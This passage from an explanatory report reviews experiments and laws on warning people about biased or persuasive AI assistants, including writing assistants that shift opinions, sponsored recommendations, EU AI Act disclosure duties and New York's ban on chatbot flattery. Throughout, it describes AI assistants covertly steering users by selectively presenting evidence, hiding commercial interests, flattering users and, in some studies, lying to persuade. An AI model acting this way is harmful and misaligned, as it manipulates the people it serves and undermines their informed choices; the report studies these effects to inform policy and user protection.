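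Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about this kind of influence in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. For some of them, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and a third group had no help.

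On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of its users who accepted none of its suggestions.

The second experiment tested the warnings. Its 1,097 participants, who had given their opinions weeks earlier, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the biased suggestions. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. According to Williams-Ceci and colleagues, neither warning reduced the shift in opinion.

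This null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because the study may have had too few participants to detect one. If the researchers divided them evenly among four groups (no assistant, an assistant but no notice, an early notice and a late notice), each group had about 270 people. The wording of the warning may also have mattered. Scientific American says the warning was about possible misinformation. Someone looking for false statements would find little to reject in a one-sided but reasonable argument, and most participants considered the assistant's suggestions reasonable and balanced.

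Writers can also judge each suggestion sensibly and still end up with a slanted essay. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, rephrased them in their own tone and tied them to their own experiences. But the assistant had strategically selected which ideas they saw, so they never had the chance to accept good points from the other side. The researchers caution that their study does not establish cause and effect.

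### Earlier alerts about biased search results

Disclosure worked better in older research on search engines. Epstein and Robertson had shown that undecided voters moved toward a candidate when a search engine ranked pages favouring that candidate first. The other pages still appeared further down, so the bias was in the order. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested ways to reduce this effect in experiments with 3,600 people from 39 countries, reported in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018).

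Epstein and Robertson (2016) reported that the biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0% without an alert, 22.1% with an alert about the bias, and 13.8% with a more forceful alert. People who saw the alerts also clicked on more of the lower-ranked results and spent more time reading them. The effect disappeared completely only when the results alternated between pages favouring each candidate.

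Noticing the bias without an alert did not have the same benefit. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites an earlier American experiment in which the opinions of the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias shifted even further than those of the rest. The reason is unknown, but these participants were not a random group. They may have read the top results closely, and so both noticed more and absorbed more.

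Alerts that work on search engines may not work as well on chatbots. A search engine gives a page of links, so a warned user can turn to lower-ranked results, but a chatbot usually gives only one answer. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), Americans asked a simulated voice assistant about two Australian politicians. A single biased answer shifted their voting preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%.

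### Why warnings work in some settings

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why warnings helped in some and not in others.

| Setting | Effect of the notice | Prior opinions to argue from | Alternatives in view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political chatbots | Cut the shift by about half, except for identity labels | Often | None | Opinion |
| Biased search rankings | Cut the shift by 43% or 65% | Few | Pages by other authors | Voting preference |
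| Choosing a book | Cut the effect by about a sixth, not statistically significant | Few | Books that the chatbot described | Choice |
| Choosing a fund | No detectable reduction | Few | The fees of both funds | Choice |
| Writing an essay | No detectable reduction | Often | None | Opinion |

Opinions may be easier to protect than choices, since a warning could make someone a little less keen on a sponsored book without making her prefer another. But this probably explains little of the difference between the studies' results. In a common statistical model of choice, persuasion adds to the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) that someone picks a product. Under this model, if the warning had halved what the persuasive chatbot added, about 43% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book, well below the observed 55.5%. If the disclosure had halved the damage from the bank's chatbot,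 49% of investors would have chosen the better fund, compared with the actual 35%. These estimates depend on the model, and none of the studies tested the explanation by applying the same warning to both an opinion and a choice.

Prior opinions are a more natural explanation. Wood and Quinn found that warned people often resist by thinking of reasons for what they already believe. Few people have reasons ready for preferring one unfamiliar fund to another. But prior opinions cannot fully explain the results, because the search alerts worked on undecided voters, while warnings failed with people who were writing about well-known issues such as the death penalty. Researchers have not tested the explanation directly by giving the same warning to people with and without an opinion on the same question.

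The search experiments offer some evidence that alternatives help. Alerted users read more of the lower-ranked pages, whose authors the search engine did not control. The book buyers could also see alternatives, but the same chatbot had described them all. The investors could see both sets of fees, but over a third of people couldn't compare them correctly even without a chatbot arguing for the wrong fund. The researchers only partly tested this explanation, because they recorded clicks but did not compare alerts with and without other pages to read. Alternatives can't be essential, since warnings also worked in political conversations that offered none.

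These two explanations may fit together. A warned person needs information or arguments to weigh against the message, which could come from memory or from an independent source. The voters had other pages to read, and many of the people in political conversations had arguments of their own. The book buyers and investors had little of either. This would explain the results in four of the five settings, but it is a hypothesis fitted to a handful of very different studies.

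Essay writers are the exception, because they had opinions to draw on and the warning still failed. One possible reason is that people who distrust an assistant can discount its arguments, but may treat those arguments as their own once they have put them in their own words. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested part of this idea and found that the assistant changed opinions more than a list of the same arguments did, so writing with it added to its influence. They did not test why. As Dolan reports, people may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments fresher in their minds.

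The experiments did not test whether writing is the reason the warnings failed. The first experiment included the list of arguments but the warnings appeared only in the second, so nobody knows whether a warning would have protected people who only read the list. If it would have, warnings would be a reasonable defence against an AI that argues with its users but a poor one against an AI that helps them write.

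## What a warning costs when the AI is right

Making an AI less persuasive protects people when the AI promotes the worse of two funds, but leaves them less well informed when the AI corrects their mistakes.

### Discernment

Discernment is usually measured as people's average belief in true claims minus their average belief in false ones. Suppose one assistant gives a fair account of a good dishwasher and another gives a slanted account of a poor one. Each account raises a shopper's belief that the dishwasher it describes is good from 50% to 80%. She believes the true claim and the false one equally, so her discernment is zero.

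A warning that halves both shifts leaves her belief at 65% in each case. The assistants have half as much influence, but her discernment is still zero. A warning that takes 15 points off her belief after the slanted account and 10 points off after the fair one raises her discernment to five points. Even then, she may be worse off overall. If nine in ten answers are fair, over ten answers the warning removes 90 points of justified confidence and only 15 points of unjustified confidence.

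To measure discernment, researchers have to show people both slanted and fair evidence. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave 985 Americans a slanted news article about abortion or gun laws. Those who first read a warning about media bias saw more bias in the article, although their attitudes did not change. Since every article was slanted, the study can't show whether the warning would also have made people see bias in a fair one. Readers also saw more bias in articles that opposed their politics, and the warning did not weaken this tendency.

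In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts about health and food safety, four correct and four false. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red label stating that AI had generated them. The label made correct posts about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale and made false posts more credible. Both changes reduced readers' discernment between correct and false posts. The researchers suggest that readers may associate AI with objectivity. Another possibility is that the label made people less sure of their judgement. The researchers had picked correct posts that earlier readers found credible and false posts that those readers found doubtful, so any loss of certainty would have moved both ratings toward the middle of the scale.

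Labels can also reduce how much people learn. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which those who knew from the start that AI had generated a public health message retained 17% less of its information.

### A warning before an accurate correction

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a stronger kind of warning in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one misconception with GPT-4.1, which was told to argue for the consensus among academic economists without making up evidence.

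Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter saw an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Half of them also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. Republicans learned that he had donated money to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements are true, but each group read only one of them, so this warning was itself strategically selective.

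| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a message and 22% did so after the stronger message. The even-handed notice interfered with the correction significantly less than either partisan message, so an ordinary general warning probably weakens a correction by less than 28%.

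The researchers used a language model to compare the transcripts and find out how people resisted. Those who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they dismissed the AI's evidence or lost interest. The British participants who read their chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also argued back, which protected them from a one-sided campaign. In this study, arguing protected people's misconceptions. A warning that makes people argue therefore improves discernment only if their objections work better against a slanted case than against a sound one.

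### How common slanted answers must be

A rough calculation shows when a warning on every conversation would do more good than harm. Orchinik and Rand estimated that warnings removed 48% of a political chatbot's influence. Treat that as the share of misleading influence that a warning removes, and treat 28% as the share of accurate influence it removes. Suppose also that slanted and accurate conversations move people equally far without a warning, and that being misled is as bad as being corrected is good. If s is the share of conversations that are slanted, then:

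net benefit = s × 48% − (1 − s) × 28%

This is positive only if s is greater than 28 ÷ (28 + 48), or about 37%. If a smaller share of conversations is slanted, people would be better off without the warning.

The two percentages come from different studies, which used different warnings and topics. The 48% comes from a study of warnings that AI can persuade or mislead, and the 28% from a study of an attack on a chatbot's political neutrality. Nobody has measured both effects for the same warning, so the 37% is only an illustration. The table shows how it changes with the assumptions.

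| Assumption | Share of conversations that must be slanted |
|---|---|
| As above | 37% |
| Best case within both 95% intervals (removes 59.5% of misleading and 16% of accurate influence) | 21% |
| Worst case within both intervals (36.8% and 40%) | 52% |
| The warning weakens both kinds of influence equally | 50% |
| Being misled is three times as bad as missing a correction | 16% |

If an even-handed notice removed only 10% of accurate influence but still 48% of misleading influence, the threshold would fall to 17%. A warning could easily meet that threshold on a retailer's own website, where the assistant has a motive to slant most of its recommendations. It is harder to justify on a general assistant that mostly answers questions about cooking or grammar.

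### Whether true claims persuade better

The calculation assumes that accurate and slanted conversations are equally persuasive. If people find true claims more convincing, a warning could remove more influence from accurate conversations, and less from slanted ones, than the calculation implies.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. After answering each question, participants discussed some of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When the AI disagreed with participants and its earlier record could not affect the comparison, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false.

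This truth advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer. The researchers' model put it at about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. The difference arose mainly because people who were both confident and correct were hard to talk out of their answers. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar product has little of this protection. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

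The AI in these experiments was free to lie, and it almost never misled people without also saying something false. The conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues are closer to strategic selection. Their truthful model lowered belief in the theories by 11.0 points, and raised it by an estimated 7.6 points when it complied with instructions to argue for them. With those figures, the threshold rises from 37% to 46%. An assistant that can't lie does less damage, so a warning that also weakens its accurate answers is harder to justify.

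### An assistant that is usually right

Many assistants give mostly good advice but repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, studied this situation in three experiments. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

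In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples it got wrong. The error rate was 20% for those who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 29% for those who read neither message. Only the message that 20% were wrong had a statistically significant effect, and only in the second half of the samples. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut these errors from about 30% to 17%. People who had read the warning were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked without it.

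The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without AI.

| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on a hard type of sample where the AI was right | Errors on the first type after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

This time, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Over all 60 samples, both groups with AI made about twice as many errors as the group without it. The researchers conclude that the warning still helped afterwards, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this evidence is weaker than the second experiment's.

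The middle column gives limited evidence of how much the warning reduced the benefit of correct advice. On these samples, the AI's correct advice reduced error by about ten percentage points for unwarned people and about eight for warned people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the other samples were so easy that people hardly needed advice, so the experiments can't show how much of the benefit is lost when the AI is far better informed than its user.

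### Why steady trust is not enough

Orchinik and Rand reported that trust in AI barely changed, but this is only weak evidence that their warning did little harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger message lowered general trust in AI by only 0.10 standard deviations, yet it left people's agreement with the misconception 0.22 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the message. A survey that measured only trust would have missed most of this harm. The two studies' findings on trust may also be consistent with each other. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations is 2 to 2.5 points, and Orchinik and Rand's data allow for a fall of up to 2.35 points.

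People can also distrust a particular system for no good reason. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

The bank's chatbot provides better evidence that a warning does little harm when the AI is right. It steered investors to the better fund just as well after the researchers disclosed the bank's interest. But that disclosure didn't protect investors from the worse fund either.

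### Labelling only some conversations

A more promising way to limit the harm is to warn people only when there is a reason to. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 conversations are slanted. That is 20%, below the 37% threshold, so under the first set of assumptions a warning on all 1,000 would do net harm. Now suppose the warning appears only on 160 of the slanted conversations and, by mistake, on 40 of the 800 fair ones. Then 80% of the conversations with a warning are slanted, and the warning does far more good than harm.

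The label also helps a user identify slanted conversations. It appears on 80% of slanted conversations and 5% of fair ones, a likelihood ratio of 16, so seeing it raises her odds that a conversation is slanted from 1:4 to 4:1. A notice on every conversation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it may remind her that slanted answers exist, but it can't help her tell which ones they are.

An operator could place such labels accurately on sponsored recommendations, but much less easily on answers that training has slanted.

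Labelling some conversations may also make people trust the rest more, which researchers call the implied truth effect. In the example, only 40 of the 800 unlabelled conversations (5%) are slanted, so a little more trust is justified, although it would make those 40 more damaging. If operators labelled only 20 of the slanted conversations and none of the fair ones, 18% of the unlabelled conversations would still be slanted, almost the same as the original 20%, so extra trust in them would be a mistake.

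Operators have a reason to leave labels off. In the British experiment, the intent disclosure also harmed people's opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot, but the identity label did not. A campaign that admits its aim could therefore lose ground to a rival that stays silent. Fear of exposure is a reason to include labels. In *The disclosure dilemma*, people who learned only afterwards that AI had generated a message trusted its source much less, though they did not suspect AI until someone told them.

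There is little direct evidence on how unlabelled AI answers benefit when other answers are labelled. Lin and Zhang's participants saw a mixture of labelled and unlabelled posts. They found correct posts more credible without a label, as the implied truth effect would predict, but false posts less credible. The study had no group that saw only unlabelled posts, so it can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of its absence. There may also be little room for trust to grow, because in one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a first conversation with the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it.

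### Warnings that people stop noticing

People respond less to a signal they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. If a warning's benefits and harms faded at the same rate, the 37% threshold would not change, but the warning would have less and less effect. An occasional label should lose its effect more slowly than a banner on every page.

The closest evidence is mixed and comes from sessions of about 13 minutes. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who had read about the 20% error rate stayed cautious throughout, while unwarned people increasingly followed the AI's bad advice. In their third experiment, errors rose during the session in both groups that used AI. These studies don't show whether the warning's effect faded or people grew to trust an assistant that was right five times out of six.

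Experience could replace a warning as its effect fades, but only if people find out when the AI was wrong. Jones and colleagues told participants in advance that their adviser "may not always be correct". Some then talked to an AI that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the AI still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, compared with 95% for an AI that had always been right. When they never learned the right answers, the figures were 89% and 90%.

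## What disclosure laws require and what they leave out

AI laws most often require a notice that tells people only that they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this notice on a persuasive chatbot and found that it made no detectable difference. Older laws make sellers and political campaigns reveal their interests, but lawmakers wrote them for advertisements and search results, so it is often unclear how they apply to a recommendation in the middle of a conversation.

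### Identity labels

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design any AI that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the aim is to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and calibrate their trust in it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed only one part of the article, giving providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

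The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases. A provider cannot rely on its terms and conditions, on the word "assistant", or on a line such as "Services on this website use AI". The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice. But a bank customer who is repeatedly reminded that her adviser is an AI still doesn't learn from those reminders which fund earns the bank more.

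A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is an AI. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly and doesn't apply it to systems open to the general public if children or other vulnerable people might be confused. A broader reading might exempt most chatbots, since nearly everyone in the British experiment knew they were dealing with an AI without a label. The label is therefore mainly for the few people who would otherwise be fooled.

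The Commission lists text auto-completion among the tools that do not need a disclosure notice, which probably exempts writing assistants like the one in the earlier experiments that shifted people's opinions on the death penalty and fracking. A separate duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could therefore publish a slanted AI-written article without a label once an editor had approved it.

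The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. This is a small step toward an intent disclosure, since a shopper who knows that an agent works for the retailer can guess that it favors the retailer. But the guidelines are not binding, and Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* argues that their treatment of agents goes beyond the literal text of the Act.

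Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which maintain an ongoing relationship with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Some laws require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated notices in long conversations.

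All of these laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions, so most would probably not cover the dishwasher assistant. But an older California law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, and the law does not then restrict how the bot selects its evidence.

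### Disclosing who pays

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise the main duties in Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which governs political advertising. Campaigns must label their advertisements as political and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to target people, they must also explain the main parameters and the logic behind the selection.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. That may be too strong, because the regulation's definition covers political messages that a sponsor spreads by any means. But the rules suit a fixed advertisement better than a chatbot that writes a new message for each person. Even if the rules applied, a voter would learn who was behind the chatbot and perhaps why it had contacted her. She would not see the chatbot's instructions, which the British experiment included on the card that halved the chatbot's influence.

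Commercial advertising has similar rules. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it does not disclose a message's commercial intent and that intent is not clear from the context. The directive also bans search results that conceal a paid advertisement or a payment for a higher ranking. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Its endorsement guides tell people who recommend a product to disclose any payment their audience would not expect. In 2023, FTC staff wrote that people should know if an AI is steering them toward a product because of a commercial relationship.

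These rules clearly cover an advertisement that appears below a chatbot's answer. They probably also cover an assistant that recommends a flight because the airline pays a commission. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often failed to mention such sponsorship, but the duty to disclose falls on the business, so an operator could hardly excuse itself by blaming the model.

The rules are harder to apply to a retailer that promotes its own goods, because its commercial intent is already apparent from the context. The shopper may not realise that the retailer earns twice as much on one dishwasher as on another, but no outside sponsor has paid for the recommendation. The rules don't cover a slant in an assistant's answers that comes from training, because nobody paid for it and the operator may not know about it.

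### Disclosing how the assistant chose its evidence

| Kind of disclosure | Where the law requires it | What the user still does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | Article 50, and companion chatbot laws in twelve US states | Whether the answer is slanted |
| General warning | Not for bias, though California makes companion chatbot operators warn that their products may not suit some minors | That true evidence can mislead |
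| Intent disclosure | Political advertising and paid promotion | The instructions, and any slant that nobody paid for |
| Rule disclosure | Only in part, through EU rules on rankings | Which facts about each product the assistant left out |

The EU's laws on rankings come closest to requiring disclosure of the selection rule. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that determines what each user sees. EU consumer law requires marketplaces where several traders sell to explain the main parameters used to rank products in search results, and how much each one matters.

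A marketplace could comply by stating that it ranks dishwashers by price, customer rating and commission. Its assistant could follow that ranking exactly and still mention only the good points of each machine. Shoppers can tell from the parameters why one product appears above another, but not why the assistant mentions a product's warranty and omits its breakdowns. The European Commission also notes that the recommender rules concern systems that, in principle, don't interact directly with users.

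None of these laws would require the retailer to disclose that its assistant found six facts against the dishwasher and left them out. The retailer would find it hard to comply honestly with a law that did. It could publish the assistant's instructions, but a language model doesn't follow a fixed rule for choosing facts.

### Rules on what an assistant may do

Some laws restrict the persuasion itself. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

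An assistant that hides six bad facts about a dishwasher might meet the first two conditions, but buying a noisy, unreliable machine is probably not a significant harm. The ban would more likely apply to a chatbot that steered people's retirement savings into a poor fund. It therefore covers the worst outcomes but not small losses, even when many people suffer them.

Ordinary consumer law may do more for the shopper. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a practice as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even when the information is factually correct. It also prohibits omitting material information that people need to make an informed decision. If a high breakdown rate counts as material, the retailer has to disclose it, and a label saying the assistant may be biased would not replace that disclosure. The FTC's standard for deception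 also covers omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice.

These rules require no new AI law, and American states are already using similar rules against a chatbot company. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had broken their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

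Investigators can find it hard to prove that an assistant selected evidence strategically. They can read what it told a customer, but they also need to know which other facts it had and whether a different aim would have changed the answer. Consumer law also does little about slanted answers on politics or personal conflicts, where the user isn't buying anything.

New York has gone further by restricting flattery. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill that bans twelve "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children under 18. The list in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data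 and algorithms trained on it.

The law covers any generative AI that converses in ordinary language and gives continuing, adaptive responses, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. It exempts chatbots that provide only customer service or product information and cannot respond on other topics. A homework tutor might therefore break the law by praising a teenager's essay too warmly, even though a retailer's exempt assistant could flatter her about her taste in headphones.

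It is unclear how warm a chatbot can be before it breaks the law. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final version dropped this condition and does not define flattery. It is also unclear whether a chatbot breaks the law by mentioning only true facts that support what the user already thinks. The factual bot in Chandra and colleagues' model misled people this way, so reading the law to cover only compliments would miss much of the danger.

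The flattery rule does not protect adults. An operator may offer them the banned features after checking their age by an approved method, and the law does not require a warning about the flattery. The operator must offer more than one way to check age, but even adults who want an agreeable chatbot have to go through a check.

### Arguments for mandatory disclosure

One argument for mandatory disclosure is that people may have a right to know who is trying to influence them, even if knowing doesn't change their decisions. A patient, for example, may have a right to know that her doctor owns shares in a drug company even if she will take the drug anyway. The European Commission includes personal autonomy and human dignity among the values that transparency protects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals a purpose, which an identity label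 does not reveal. The argument from autonomy therefore supports disclosing intent more strongly than it supports the identity labels that most laws require.

Notices also cost operators little and leave people free to choose, whereas New York's flattery rule requires age checks and constant control over a chatbot's tone. However, a warning can weaken the effect of accurate answers.

A required statement can also make firms easier to hold to account. Suppose a law requires every shopping assistant to disclose whether it earns a commission. If an assistant says it doesn't and a journalist finds a contract showing it does, the operator has made a false statement. Without the law, a regulator would have to show that the operator's silence misled people. Article 50's simpler duty can be enforced too. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, and fines can reach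 €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Firms may change their behaviour even when most users ignore the notice, because journalists, auditors and competitors read it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of such effects in other markets. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards also changed how health care providers behaved, though partly by making them more selective about their patients.

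An intent disclosure could create similar pressure, because people who read one in the British experiment supported stronger penalties against the campaign. An identity label is unlikely to create much competitive pressure, because every chatbot carries the same statement that it is an AI, whereas restaurants compete over hygiene grades that differ.

### Arguments against it

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against these rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argued that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, firms present it clearly, and people read, understand and use it. All three tasks are difficult, and people usually fail at the last, often for good reasons. A single notice can be too long to read, and even short ones accumulate until nobody can attend to them all.

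This criticism affects the four kinds of disclosure differently. An identity label is short enough to read, but it soon becomes one of hundreds that people ignore. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and advises providers to fit their notices to the context. A full rule disclosure could become too long to read, since an assistant that has searched hundreds of reviews may have left out hundreds of facts.

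The intent disclosure in the British experiment is a partial counterexample, because it was short and it worked. But participants could not skip it, so the experiment shows only that people can use a good notice when they read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object that people mostly won't read such notices in daily life.

The two scholars also observed that people generally want advice more than data. This is a plausible reason to rely on experts instead of disclosures, but relying on experts helps less when the expert is the source of the problem. A shopper who can't interpret breakdown statistics might sensibly ask an assistant to explain them, but the retailer may have instructed that assistant to sell.

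A notice can also protect the firm instead of the customer. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the federal law prescribing warnings on cigarette packets blocked state-law claims that manufacturers should have included stronger warnings in their advertising. An AI company might similarly argue that users knew about the risk because the law required the company to tell them.

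Lawmakers can stop companies from using disclosure to escape liability. The European Commission stresses that compliance with Article 50 does not show that an AI system is lawful, so a correctly labelled but manipulative chatbot can still break the ban in Article 5. New York's law voids any contract term that waives or shifts liability for a violation. But a notice may still help a company informally. If a court must decide whether a reasonable customer was deceived, a banner that the customer saw every day is useful evidence for the defence.

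In the United States, mandatory notices also raise the question of when the government may compel speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, unless the requirement was unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled that California had probably violated the Constitution by making clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions.

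Courts would probably uphold rules requiring the statements "You are chatting with an AI" and "We earn a commission from this airline", because both are factual. A rule requiring "This assistant may be biased" is more open to challenge, because an operator could sincerely deny the statement. Political speech has stronger protection than advertising, though in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring sponsors of political advertisements to identify themselves. A rule that made campaigns publish their chatbots' instructions would go further than those rules.

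These objections don't necessarily favour conduct rules, which may be harder to defend. A ban on flattery restricts what a chatbot can write, while a notice only adds to it. American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that such output was protected speech. This uncertainty may be one reason legislators prefer notices.

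Intent disclosures could also penalise campaigns with worthwhile aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support for their policies. A health ministry that instructed its chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to show the same kind of card as a lobbying group, and could lose influence and goodwill.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels to educate users about harms, and not to make a scapegoat of sycophancy. Ambrose does, however, recommend requiring chatbots to disclose paid content.

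### An experiment with labels in an AI market

Most experiments on warnings give people one source and measure how much they discount it. Disclosure could also help people choose between sources, which Erlei and colleagues tested with 330 participants. Participants earned money for correct answers in three tasks: spotting skin cancer in photographs, deciding on loan applications and identifying fake hotel reviews.

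In each of 30 rounds, participants could answer a yes-or-no question themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and poor ones only 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was low for two-thirds of the poor systems but high for the other third and for every good system. The score was true but left out the quality of the data behind each system.

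The fourth column of the table gives the result for someone who picks at random among the systems with a high score.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Delegated to a lemon without a score | Delegated to a lemon with a score | Expected from a random pick among high scores | Extra correct answers per ten rounds with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 6% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 57% | 35% | 33% | 0.8 |
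| 9 | 92% | 85% | 75% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems when lemons were not too common. The researchers suggest that a market full of lemons made the scores harder to interpret, but the scores were also less informative in that market. With nine lemons, only one of the four high-scoring systems was good, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would usually have picked a lemon.

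A third version, tested only in the market with nine lemons, also disclosed data quality, so participants could identify the one good system with certainty. They gave about three more correct answers per ten rounds than people without any information. However, they delegated only 58% of the questions to AI, and so gave about five fewer correct answers over the 30 rounds than they could have.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that light, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, detailed ones. Their results give only limited support for this. Full disclosure helped far more than the accuracy score alone in the one market where they tested both. Full disclosure also consisted of only two figures per system, so the experiment can't show whether people would cope with a long report.

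The experiment disclosed quality, not bias or intent, and the scores were always true. The sellers could not respond to disclosure by changing their products or prices, whereas real senders adapt to it. Participants also learned after every round whether the answer was right, which shoppers seldom do. Still, the results suggest that disclosure can help people choose between assistants without calculating how much to discount the advice. A shopper who sees that one assistant earns a commission and another does not can use the second. She would still be at risk if the second was slanted for a reason the label didn't cover, just as a lemon can have a high accuracy score.

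### Binding and auditable intent disclosures

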